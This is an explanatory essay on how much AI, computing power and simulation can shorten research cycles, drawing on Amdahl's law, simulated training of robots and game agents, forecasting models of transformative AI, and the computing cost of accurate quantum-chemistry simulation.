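# How far computing power and simulation can speed up research, and what that means for AI timelines

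## What sets the speed of research?

Scientific research is largely a cycle of devising a test for an idea, running it, and using the result to choose the next idea. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already search the literature, write analysis code, propose experiments and, in some laboratories, direct the machines that run them. People disagree widely about how much AI could speed up research. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Blekhman disputes this in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, arguing that most of the time in biomedical research goes on things other than thinking, such as growing cells, recruiting patients and waiting for permits.

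Part of the optimists' case rests on computing power. A computer can give an AI system simulated experience, meaning trials in a computer model of a task instead of in the real world, and can often run them much faster than real trials. The dispute also applies to AI development, which is itself a kind of research. If AI speeds up that research, then transformative AI, which would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, should arrive sooner. How much sooner depends on what was holding the research back.

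### The research cycle

In a research cycle, a researcher asks a question, designs a test, runs it, and gets a result that shapes the next question. The biophysicist John Platt described a strict version in *Strong Inference* (1964). The researcher devises several rival hypotheses, designs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, and starts again with finer hypotheses about whatever has survived. Platt compared this to climbing a tree, where the result at each fork picks the branch. A chemistry student identifying an unknown sample works this way, adding one reagent and using the colour of the solid that settles out to choose the next.

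Research is hard to speed up because the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the last one. In principle, scientists could run every possible follow-up at once, but the number of experiments grows exponentially. If each experiment has two possible results, and each result leads to a different next experiment, a sequence of ten experiments becomes 1,023 when every branch is run in parallel. Scientists would also have to write out the whole tree in advance, and in real research they usually think of later hypotheses only after seeing earlier results.

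One pass from idea to result can take hours or many months. Platt describes three physicists who tested whether certain particle reactions preserve mirror symmetry. They thought of the experiment over supper, had rearranged their apparatus by midnight, and had the answer by four in the morning. Blekhman notes that biologists may spend many months breeding mice with a particular genotype, and for some diseases must then wait for the mice to grow old.

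In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divide the biomedical research cycle into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming hypotheses, designing the experiment, getting ethics approval and permits, running the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and publishing it. They class only running the experiment as physical and the other eight tasks as mainly cognitive. But those eight may take much less than eight ninths of the time, and a task such as ethics approval consists largely of waiting for other people.

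### Latency and throughput

The speed of research can be measured as latency or throughput. Latency is the time one research cycle takes from beginning to end. Throughput is the number of cycles, or of experiments, a laboratory finishes in a given period. A laboratory that buys a second set of equipment can double its throughput without changing its latency.

Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and ran 688 experiments in 8 days. Doing them by hand would have taken 344 days, at an estimated half a day each, so the system was about 40 times faster. But if all 16 places stayed full around the clock, each experiment took about four and a half hours, close to half a working day, so nearly all of the gain came from running experiments in parallel and around the clock.

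Running more experiments at once helps most when they don't depend on each other's results. A chemist looking for the best of 688 known recipes can test them in any order, or all together, so extra machines shorten the search almost in proportion. But if the chemist needs each result to choose the next recipe, being able to run 16 at once helps very little. Most projects involve both kinds of work.

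*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes AI systems that could generate experimental designs far faster than researchers can carry them out, let alone interpret the results. The surplus designs then wait in a queue, and the laboratory finishes no more experiments than before. It may finish better ones if it has a good way to choose which designs to run first.

### Amdahl's law

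The standard tool for reasoning about partial speed-ups comes from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, observed that about 40% of the instructions in typical computing jobs were data housekeeping, which had to happen in sequence. Engineers might halve that share on a special-purpose machine but would hardly cut it to a third. However many processors then divided up the rest of the job, Amdahl reckoned, the whole could run only five to seven times faster. The paper makes its case in words. Later writers gave the argument its usual form:

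S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part being improved, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the resulting speed-up of the whole. As s grows without limit, S approaches 1/(1 − p).

In a research cycle of 100 days, thought and analysis might take 40 days and experiment 60. If an AI system makes the thought and analysis 100 times faster, p is 0.4 and s is 100. The 40 days shrink to 0.4, but the experiment still takes 60, so the cycle takes 60.4 days, a speed-up of only 1.66. Infinitely fast thought would save only another 0.4 days. If thought and analysis are 100 times faster and simulation also cuts the experimental time by five sixths, to 10 days, the cycle takes 10.4 days, a speed-up of 9.6.

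| Change to the cycle | Thought and analysis (days) | Experiment (days) | Whole cycle (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| Thought 100 times faster | 0.4 | 60 | 60.4 | 1.66 |
| Five sixths of experiment removed | 40 | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| Both | 0.4 | 10 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

Neither change does much alone, but together they speed up the cycle by far more than 1.66 times 2, because each removes a bottleneck that limited the benefit of the other. This calculation ignores the simulation's own running time. If the simulation took five days to run, the cycle would take 15.4 days and the speed-up would fall to 6.5.

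With s as large as AI might make it, the overall speedup depends almost entirely on p, and people who invoke the law disagree widely about p. Blekhman assumes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, so a hundredfold gain there saves less than 5% of the time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that 90% of scientific labour is routine work that AI can speed up, and that the other 10% is insight that has to come in sequence. That caps the overall speedup at tenfold, close to Amodei's forecast. Blekhman also treats laboratory work as part of the slow remainder, while *The Novelty Bottleneck* includes running assays and screening compounds in the work that gets faster. Neither estimate of p comes from timing real projects.

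Blekhman's 5% excludes data analysis and the planning of follow-up experiments, which may cause much of the delay. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes discovery pipelines that sit idle until a researcher has time to analyse the data, design the next experiment or arrange access to a facility. The share also differs between fields. Mathematicians test ideas by proving them, and software such as the proof checker Lean can verify a proof without a laboratory, so *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical disciplines will speed up first.

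Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work, but good thinking can reduce it. The time to a discovery is roughly the length of one cycle multiplied by the number of cycles that must be done in sequence. At a 1958 conference that Platt describes, the physicist Leo Szilard told biologists that stupid experiments, finished at the rate of one a year, might take 50 years to show how cells make proteins. He said that anyone who stopped to think would see only about five ways it could happen, and that a few experiments would tell them apart. On his figures, thinking first would produce the answer perhaps ten times sooner without making any experiment faster. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that even where physical tests set the pace, an AI system that can compare all the earlier results with all the remaining hypotheses can improve the design of the next test.

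The writer Kevin Kelly argues against relying on this in *Thinkism*, an essay on the site The Technium. He says that nobody can work out how a cell ages by reasoning alone, because the necessary data do not exist yet, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations have the same limit, since somebody has to check them against the real system, at the speed that system runs. Kelly's view is partly compatible with Szilard's. Thought can discard hypotheses that existing evidence already counts against, and Szilard believed that biology in 1958 had a great many of those, but further progress then requires new measurements.

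### A year of thought in a day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern Branwen uses a device from a Japanese cartoon to ask how useful faster thinking would be by itself. Two people enter a sealed chamber and live and age a full year while one day passes outside, a speed-up of 365 times. Nothing goes in or out during that year, so they have only the food, books and equipment they brought and cannot ask anyone outside a question.

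Branwen finds surprisingly few uses for a chamber in which time passes faster than it does outside. It helps with urgent, self-contained work, such as programmers clearing a year's backlog of bugs or hedge fund analysts trying to get a result before their rivals. Pure mathematicians could work inside, but they are seldom in enough of a hurry to make it worthwhile. Clinical trials are impossible because the patients are outside. Amdahl's law limits even the programmers' gain, since their new code must still be tested under real conditions before customers can use it. A group shut away for a year without critics can also spend most of that time on a mistake that an outsider would have caught quickly.

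An AI system, or a human brain emulated on a computer, looks at first like a person in the chamber. Branwen gives four reasons why the likeness fails:

- The computer mind can communicate. A web page that loads in one second costs it six minutes of its own time, which is irritating but far better than a year's silence, and it can turn to another task while it waits.
- It lives off the outside world's power stations and chip factories, so it does not have to carry a year's supplies with it.
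- It can draw on outside resources and has options for changing itself that a person in the chamber lacks.
- It does not age. Twelve doctorates would use up a human being's best decades, but not an emulated brain's.

These are good reasons to expect more from fast machine minds than from the chamber, and Branwen suspects that sceptics who scoff at a "brain in a box" are picturing the chamber without realising it. For the research cycle, though, these advantages mostly improve throughput. A mind that works on a hundred other problems while a cell culture grows wastes no time, but the culture still takes just as long to grow. The chamber has one advantage over a fast computer because it speeds up everything inside it, not only computation. Branwen can imagine using it to age cheese or to run a study of ageing in monkeys. A fast computer could speed up the monkey study only if the monkeys were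 simulated.

### Four different speed-ups

Claims about AI and research often conflate four quantities: the time saved on a task, the number of experiments saved, the length of the research cycle, and a field's rate of progress. A large gain in one can come with a small gain, or even a loss, in another.

Time saved on a task is the easiest gain to measure but also the one most easily misread, because people change what they do when some of their work becomes faster. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code. AI halves the time per piece of code, so the same work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. But the engineer uses the two spare hours to write four more pieces of code. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken twelve hours, so the gain measured this way is 50%.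 The increase in the value of the work should lie between these two figures, so long as the engineer divides the day sensibly. The figures differ more when people take up a task only because AI lets them do it in almost no time. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks".

Saving experiments matters most when each one is expensive. Researchers who study automated laboratories report the saving as an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target divided by the number the tested method needs. A method with a high acceleration factor may not save any calendar time. Suppose a laboratory can reach a target by running 100 experiments together in one day, and a program can reach it with 20, chosen one after another and run one a day. The program's acceleration factor is 5, but it takes 19 days longer.

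Shorter cycles need not speed up a whole field by the same factor, because some cycles produce nothing, some results go unread, and other inputs may run short. In AI development, estimates of the speed-up shrink as the measure moves from code written to overall progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a poll that March, its research staff put their own output at about four times what it would have been without AI, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from the eightfold figure and estimated a researcher uplift of about 2.5, meaning that the AI tools were worth as much as having everyone work 2.5 times faster. AI progress would speed up by less than that, because it also depends on computing power,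 and extra labour can only partly make up for a lack of computing power (economists call the degree to which it can the elasticity of substitution). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is one of Anthropic's models) estimates that even a true fourfold uplift would make AI progress only about 1.75 times faster. This last figure is a progress multiplier, which is a field's pace divided by its pace without the help, or in some stated earlier period. Forecasts need this multiplier, but hardly anyone can measure it directly.

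### What counts as transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky set out the usual definition of transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016. It is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself. The definition doesn't require consciousness, or skill at everything humans can do.

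Many people use "transformative" for much smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), note that consultants apply it to changes in how firms operate, and they propose distinguishing levels of transformation. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that readers hear "fourth industrial revolution" and picture something far too small. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or either world war.

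Muehlhauser also separates the arrival of such AI from its effects. Open Philanthropy had given at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, by which it meant that the transition might be more or less locked in by then, with much of the change still to come. In a forecast, faster AI research therefore brings the date of arrival forward, and the speed of research in medicine, energy and manufacturing determines how long the rest of the world then takes to change.

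## How can computing power stand in for experience?

Many AI systems learn skills by reinforcement learning. The system tries something, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This takes an enormous number of trials. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a project to train a robot hand to turn a block between its fingers. The researchers couldn't train it on the real hand because their method needed millions of samples and physical trials were slow and costly. They used a simulator instead, and the system got through about 100 years of practice in 50 hours.

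The argument that computing power can replace experience generalises from cases like this. It rests on four premises:

- A simulator runs a trial faster than the world does.
- Many copies of the simulator can run at once, and one learner can use all the results.
- Software can score each outcome automatically.
- What the system learns in the simulator carries over to the real task.

When all four conditions hold, computing power can supply the practice a skill requires, and a computer with enough processors can learn in a few days what would take a person several lifetimes of trials. How many of the conditions hold depends a good deal on the task.

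### Self-play

Games are the easiest case because the simulator is the game itself, so the skill is sure to carry over. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base in matches of about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the AI company OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play the game.

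OpenAI Five learned by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. A large pool of machines ran the games. In 80% of the matches the newest version of the system controlled both teams, and in the rest it faced an older version. Several times a second, a neural network took in about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and chose an action for each character. Software scored each team's play, giving credit for winning and for smaller achievements such as collecting resources, then subtracting whatever the other team had earned. Another set of processors pooled the experience from all the matches, adjusted the network towards actions that had turned out better than expected, and sent the new version back to the machines running the matches. The opponents improved at the same rate as the learner, so nobody had to find suitable ones.

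The AI laboratory DeepMind used a more elaborate method to train AlphaStar, its system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the system first learned to imitate recorded human games, then played in a league of many versions of itself, each with its own objective, such as beating one particular opponent. The league kept earlier versions as opponents so that later ones wouldn't lose the ability to beat them. AlphaStar was eventually rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

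Even in a perfect simulator, a broader task can require much more experience. OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, but it could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI (2019) had tried training it on up to 25. It improved, but too slowly to reach professional standard before the championship match.

### Where the hundred years came from

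Andrychowicz and colleagues generated a hundred years (about 876,600 hours) of simulated experience in 50 hours, which is about 17,500 times real time. They used 384 machines with 16 processor cores each, or 6,144 cores in all. If each core ran one simulated hand, each hand moved only about 2.9 times as fast as a real one, and the rest of the speedup came from running 6,144 hands in parallel.

OpenAI Five trained on matches that ran at about half the speed of real ones. Berner and colleagues chose that speed because the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many matches in parallel. Over ten months the system played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, which OpenAI gives as an average of 250 years a day. That average fits the 180 days of actual training. Restarts and discarded work took up the remaining time, and the average over the full ten months was nearer 150 years a day. To play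 250 years a day at half speed, OpenAI would have needed roughly 180,000 matches running at once.

| System | Simulated experience | Time taken | Multiple of real time | Speed of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | about 100 years | 50 hours | 17,500 | about 2.9 times real time |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years | 180 days of training | 91,000 | about half real time |
| AlphaStar | up to 200 years per agent | 14 days | 5,200 | not published |

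So in the two cases where the premise about a faster simulator can be checked, simulation mainly raised throughput. Latency hardly improved, and for Dota 2 it got worse, since a match took about an hour and a half instead of 45 minutes. OpenAI could tolerate this because the learner didn't have to wait for a match to end. The machines sent in data about once a minute, and points for small gains let the software score play before the match was over.

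Adding copies also eventually brings diminishing returns, though Andrychowicz and colleagues had not gone far past that point. With eight times as many processors, the simulated hand reached a given level of skill about 5.5 times sooner. Doubling the processors again let it reach a higher level about 1.8 times sooner.

### From a simulated hand to a real one

A robot trained in a simulator can learn tricks that work only because the simulator is inaccurate. In this simulator, all surfaces were rigid and motors turned the finger joints directly, whereas tendons move the joints of the real hand. Modelling the true mechanics would have been difficult or impossible in that kind of software.

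The team used domain randomisation, which replaces one carefully tuned simulator with many slightly different ones. At the start of each trial, the software drew new values for the friction, the size and weight of the block, the strength of the motors, and the direction and force of gravity. It added delays, sensor noise and small random shoves. For the part of the system that used camera images, it also varied the lighting, colours and camera positions. A trick that depends on one exact value of friction fails under most of these conditions, so the system had to learn to adapt to whatever hand and block it was given. It seems to have done so partly by experiment. After the hand had handled a block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from the network's internal memory, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

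This robustness required much more practice. Without randomisation, the system learned to turn the simulated block in about 3 years of simulated practice, or an hour and a half of real time. With randomisation, it needed the full 100 years to reach the same performance, so about 97 of those years went on coping with the simulator's inaccuracy.

Randomisation was worth the extra computation, because without it the system barely worked outside the simulator. The researchers counted how many times in a row the hand could turn the block to a requested position, stopping at 50. The median was 50 in simulation. On the real hand it was 13 with randomisation and 0 without, though each of these medians comes from only ten trials, and the results with randomisation ranged from 1 to 50. With an eight-sided prism, the median fell from 30 in simulation to 5 on the real hand. With a ball, the hand failed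 after a few turns, perhaps because nobody had randomised the physics of rolling.

Simulating a century of practice took about two days, but testing the result still depended on one fragile robot hand, so even a small amount of testing was slow. The hand kept breaking, and each repair changed how it behaved. Sometimes an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't contain.

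Roboticists still use this method. *Survey of Learning-based Approaches for Robotic In-Hand Manipulation* (2024) describes domain randomisation as the most common way to bridge the gap between simulation and reality. Its examples include a later OpenAI hand that trained only in simulation and manipulated a real Rubik's cube. *DeXtreme* (2022) randomised the physics and other features of the simulation to teach a hand agile manipulation, then measured the results on a real hand. *ClutterDexGrasp* (2025) applied training in simulation to grasping objects in cluttered scenes. All of this work concerns rigid objects and robot hands, whose physics engineers understand fairly well, but nobody can write down the equations for most tasks.

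### Simulators that learn from recordings

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each possible action. An agent can then practise inside these predictions, so nobody has to program the rules. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes one called Dreamer 4, built for the video game Minecraft. Its task was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 trained without interacting with the game, using only 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, with their key presses and mouse movements.

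The training had three stages. First, one network learned to compress each video frame into a short code, and a second learned to predict the next code from the earlier ones and the player's action. The researchers then extended the second network so that, given a task such as making a pickaxe, it also predicted what the players would do and whether they would succeed. This produced an automatic scorer and an agent that imitated the players. In the last stage, the agent practised inside the world model. Starting from a recorded moment, the agent repeatedly chose an action and the world model generated the next frame. The scorer graded the resulting sequence, and the training software used the grade to adjust the agent.

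The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in the real game over 1,000 hour-long attempts, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven. That's low, but no earlier system had found any diamonds after learning from recordings alone. A rival agent that started from a general-purpose vision and language model and imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of attempts and found no diamonds. Practice in imagination helped most with the hardest steps.

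Dreamer 4 is a slow simulator. It generates 21 frames a second on one graphics processor, and Minecraft runs at 20, so each copy gains experience at about the speed of the game. Any large speed-up again has to come from running many copies in parallel. The model also keeps only the last 9.6 seconds in context. People who tried to play inside it completed 14 of 16 set tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, though the objects in their inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

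A world model is also limited by the recordings it is trained on. When Hafner and colleagues trained a version only on footage of Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it predicted poorly in the Nether, an underworld of lava. Adding footage of the Nether and another unusual region, without any record of which keys the players had pressed there, closed about three quarters of the gap between a model trained with no key presses and one trained with all of them. Ordinary video, which is plentiful, can replace a lot of expensive labelled data. But someone must still have filmed the place, so a world model's predictions about an experiment that nobody has run would be guesses.

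Google DeepMind built its Genie models to generate a variety of worlds to explore from text descriptions. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that Genie 2 could sustain a scene for up to 20 seconds and did not respond in real time. Genie 3, from 2025, can sustain one for several minutes and retains up to a minute of what it has shown. Google tested it by giving one of its AI agents a list of goals to pursue in the generated worlds. Parker-Holder, who helps lead the project, told Engadget in *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* that developers wouldn't yet use it as their only training environment, but that it could already reveal some unsafe behaviour, even in imperfect settings. DeepMind thinks it needs worlds that last for hours. Hafner and colleagues add that models of this type often need many processors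 to run one scene, which also makes running copies expensive.

### Tasks that software can mark

Developers can often train language models without simulation. A reinforcement-learning environment for a language model consists of a task, some tools, and a program that checks the result. In a coding environment, the model might receive a buggy program, edit the code and run it. Tests then check whether the bug is gone. The model attempts the same task many times, and training strengthens whatever distinguished the successful attempts. The bugs it fixes in training are real bugs, so the gap between training and real use is much smaller than it was for the robot hand.

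Computing power has also stood in for experience in mathematics. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, see this as the start of a new period. They argue that AI systems have nearly exhausted the human writing that could still improve them, and that imitating people can't take a system past what people know. Learning from experience doesn't have this limit, they argue, because a better system generates better data. It does require a "grounded" reward, which is based on a measured consequence in the world rather than a human expert's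 opinion of whether an action looks sensible. An expert who marks down an unfamiliar but better strategy teaches the system to avoid it.

The two acknowledge that systems that mastered board games and video games did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They expect the breadth of language models to change that, and rewards to come from many kinds of measurements, such as exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels.

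Most of those measurements, however, depend on real events that computing power can't speed up. A pupil sits the exam at the end of the course, however fast the tutor thinks. Silver and Sutton accept that even a drug designed with AI needs real trials, and suggest that such waits could act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. Their essay therefore supports the claim that experience will make AI far more capable, but gives much less support to the claim that computing power can supply that experience. It supports both claims only where a computer can also produce the measurement, as with proofs, programs and some simulated materials.

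In those areas the practice is cheap. An essay on Redwood Research's blog gives a rough guess of $10 to $1,000 in computing to train on one hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 long attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. One reader thought developers would want more like 10,000 attempts, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at the same prices. Having people do the task thousands of times would cost far more than either figure.

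### A trillion times more computing power

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked what extra computing power could achieve by itself. He imagined that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, and considered what researchers could have built by the end of 2020 with the ideas they had. AlphaStar took about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, so its counterpart in the imagined world could have used 10^35.

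Kokotajlo sketched five projects. One was a network the size of a human brain that plays about 30,000 video games, each for as long as AlphaStar played StarCraft. Another was a virtual planet on which researchers rerun evolution. The project closest to ordinary research was "Skunkworks", which combines simulated engineering with evolutionary search. Software generates a set of designs, simulates how each would perform, makes variations on the best and repeats. NASA had already flown antennas designed this way, which worked much better than the contractor's designs they replaced and took less human effort to design.

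Skunkworks would do the same for something like a rocket engine. Each simulation would use a million times more computing power than today's, and the search would try 1,000 variations in each of 1,000 generations. The entire search would use a trillion times as much computing power as one simulation does now, so the imagined computers would finish it in about the time one simulation takes today. An engineering team could go through a thousand rounds of design, test and redesign without building anything. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that a world with this much computing power would have transformative AI within five years.

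A reviewer objected that the examples list inputs but not outcomes. The reviewer wrote that Skunkworks amounts to saying that a trillion times more computing power would presumably be useful for engineering simulations. Readers see the large numbers and assume that something remarkable must follow. This is a good criticism. A thousand generations of search might improve an engine enormously, or the gains might stop after fifty, and the example gives no way to tell which.

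Kokotajlo largely conceded that he hadn't argued for the outcomes. He replied that he had wanted to isolate the question that most affected forecasts, and lacked the space to go through each design. He was also reluctant to publish detailed plans for powerful AI. He would have argued that AI systems had improved steadily and gained new abilities with scale. This supports the brain-sized game player more than Skunkworks, because a trend in neural networks isn't evidence of how much better a rocket simulation gets.

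An aerospace engineer raised a different doubt, about fidelity, meaning how closely a simulation's results match the real system. Many problems in the engineer's work, such as how liquid propellant sloshes in a tank in zero gravity, lacked good experimental data. Running a model a million times more finely doesn't correct a wrong assumption in it. Collecting the missing data takes physical experiments, which could easily use up the few years the scenario allows.

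Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He said engineers already had simulations accurate enough to be useful, so far more computing power should make them more useful, but he didn't know whether that would be enough to transform anything. He defended the virtual planet more firmly, because its physics need only be complex enough for intelligence to evolve, and needn't match ours. This seems right. A simulator needs realistic physics to predict whether an engine will explode, but not to develop general problem-solving.

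### Tasks that take years to judge

Kokotajlo designed his question to fit a forecasting model that Ajeya Cotra produced for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system using the ideas of the time, with a median of roughly 10^35 operations. That median implies a 50% chance that this much computation would be enough, while Kokotajlo put the chance at 90%.

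One of the most important quantities in Cotra's model is the effective horizon length. This is how much experience a system needs, on average, to tell whether a small change in its behaviour has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word of a text finds out at once. A system learning to plan a marketing campaign might have to wait until the campaign is over. In simplified form, the cost of training is

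C = f × H × N

where f is the computation the system uses per second of its own experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and N is the number of trials it needs. With f and N fixed, lengthening the horizon from one second to one day makes training 86,400 times more expensive. A horizon of one year makes it about 30 million times more expensive, which would consume more than half of Kokotajlo's twelve factors of ten.

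Running a company is a hard test of the argument. Suppose a developer wants to train an AI chief executive by trial and error, and judges each trial by how the company is doing after five years. With enough money, ten thousand real companies could run in parallel, which would help separate good decisions from luck, something nobody can do reliably with one company. But the first results would still take five years to arrive, and ten rounds of learning would take fifty. People would also need to check that the AI was acting legally, which would slow each company further.

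The speed of a single copy matters a great deal here, unlike with the robot hand. A simulator that ran companies at 1,000 times real time would get through the ten rounds in about 18 days. But it would have to reproduce the behaviour of employees, customers, competitors and regulators, and we have no equations for that. Randomising the simulated customers might help a little, as randomising friction did. However, Andrychowicz and colleagues knew which physical quantities to vary and could try the result on a real hand the same day. A developer with a simulated economy would need years to discover which important feature was missing.

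A system can avoid this problem by learning before a trial is complete. The horizon in Cotra's model is "effective" because a system can often judge a decision long before the task ends. OpenAI Five received points for resources well before it won a match. Dreamer 4 learned to estimate its future rewards, so it could learn from imagined sequences much shorter than the 20-minute search for a diamond. Its designers also guided it through a series of smaller tasks leading to the diamond. A company produces many early signals too, such as monthly sales and the number of customers who leave, but these are less reliable than points in a game because a firm can raise this month's sales by selling at a loss.

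Human executives don't learn from thousands of failed companies either. They bring skills they learned elsewhere, and an AI system might do the same. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra asks the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan whether better AI might carry over what it learns in areas where data is easy to collect. Narayanan holds that AI systems can learn to handle the odd cases that come up in real work, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks, and that this limits how fast AI can progress. The robot hand partly supports both views. Its skill carried over from a simulator that was wrong in many respects, but the median fell from 50 turns in simulation to 13 on the real hand, and even to reach 13 the researchers had to work out in advance what the simulator might have got wrong.

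## Which experiments can a simulation replace?

The robot hand could learn from an inaccurate simulator because it only needed a skill that worked under many slightly different conditions. Scientists usually need a number, such as how tightly a drug binds to a protein or the temperature at which an alloy melts, and an inaccurate simulation gives them the wrong one. More computing power can make a simulation more accurate, but in many fields the amount needed rises so steeply that even enormous computers can handle only small problems.

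### What accuracy costs in chemistry

Chemists have known the basic law of their subject since 1926, when Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs electrons. Electrons hold molecules together, so anyone who could solve the equation for a large molecule could work out how it reacts without making it. But Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, explain that the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of electrons. If each extra electron doubled the work, the trillionfold increase in computing power that Kokotajlo imagined would let chemists add about 40 electrons, the number in four water molecules.

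Chemists therefore approximate, usually with density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the full description of the electrons with their density, a single quantity that varies from point to point in space. DFT would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional. Since nobody does, chemists choose among hundreds of approximations to it. For more reliable answers, they use coupled-cluster theory, usually the version called CCSD(T). *Coupled Cluster con MōLe* (2026) describes CCSD(T) as the "gold standard" of quantum chemistry, but says it requires too much computation for routine use on anything except small molecules.

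The computing time for standard DFT grows roughly as N³, where N is the size of the system, and the time for CCSD(T) grows roughly as N⁷. Doubling the system therefore multiplies the computing time by about 2³ = 8 with DFT and 2⁷ = 128 with CCSD(T). The table shows the computing times if both methods take one minute on the smallest molecule.

| Size of molecule | DFT | CCSD(T) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 minute | 1 minute |
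| 2 times larger | 8 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 4 times larger | 64 minutes | 11 days |
| 8 times larger | 8.5 hours | 4 years |

Actual running times also depend on the hardware and on how efficiently the program is written, but the exponents limit how much extra computing power helps. With a trillion times more computing power, DFT could handle systems 10,000 times larger, while CCSD(T) could handle systems only about 52 times larger.

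DFT needs less computing power but is less accurate. Chemists aim for errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier it must cross. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of more than 150. Luise and colleagues say that because DFT often misses this target, computer searches for new molecules and materials send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

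Microsoft's Skala uses a neural network for the unknown functional and leaves the rest of the DFT calculation unchanged. Its developers trained the current version on about 400,000 highly accurate energy differences. On a standard set of chemical problems, its weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol, lower than that of leading functionals that need more computation. Skala makes DFT more accurate for a given amount of computation, but the amount required still grows as N³.

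### Learning to imitate the calculation

A surrogate model avoids that growth by skipping the calculation. Researchers run the slow simulation on many examples and train a neural network to predict its results. For molecules, the network predicts the energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' types and positions, without working out what the electrons are doing. Chemists call such networks machine-learned interatomic potentials. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, AIMNet2, needs only seconds on a single graphics processor, and that its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the molecule.

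Most of the computing happens before anyone uses the model. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi et al., 2025) describes a training collection of more than 140 million DFT calculations, made largely at Meta. *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?* (Lee and Dieng, 2025) puts the computing time for the 101 million calculations used to train several leading models at no less than 6 billion processor-hours, or about 60 hours each. A surrogate trained on those calculations has to replace about 100 million others before it saves any computing power overall. That's plausible for a public dataset that chemists everywhere can use, but a laboratory that needs only 5,000 calculations should run them directly.

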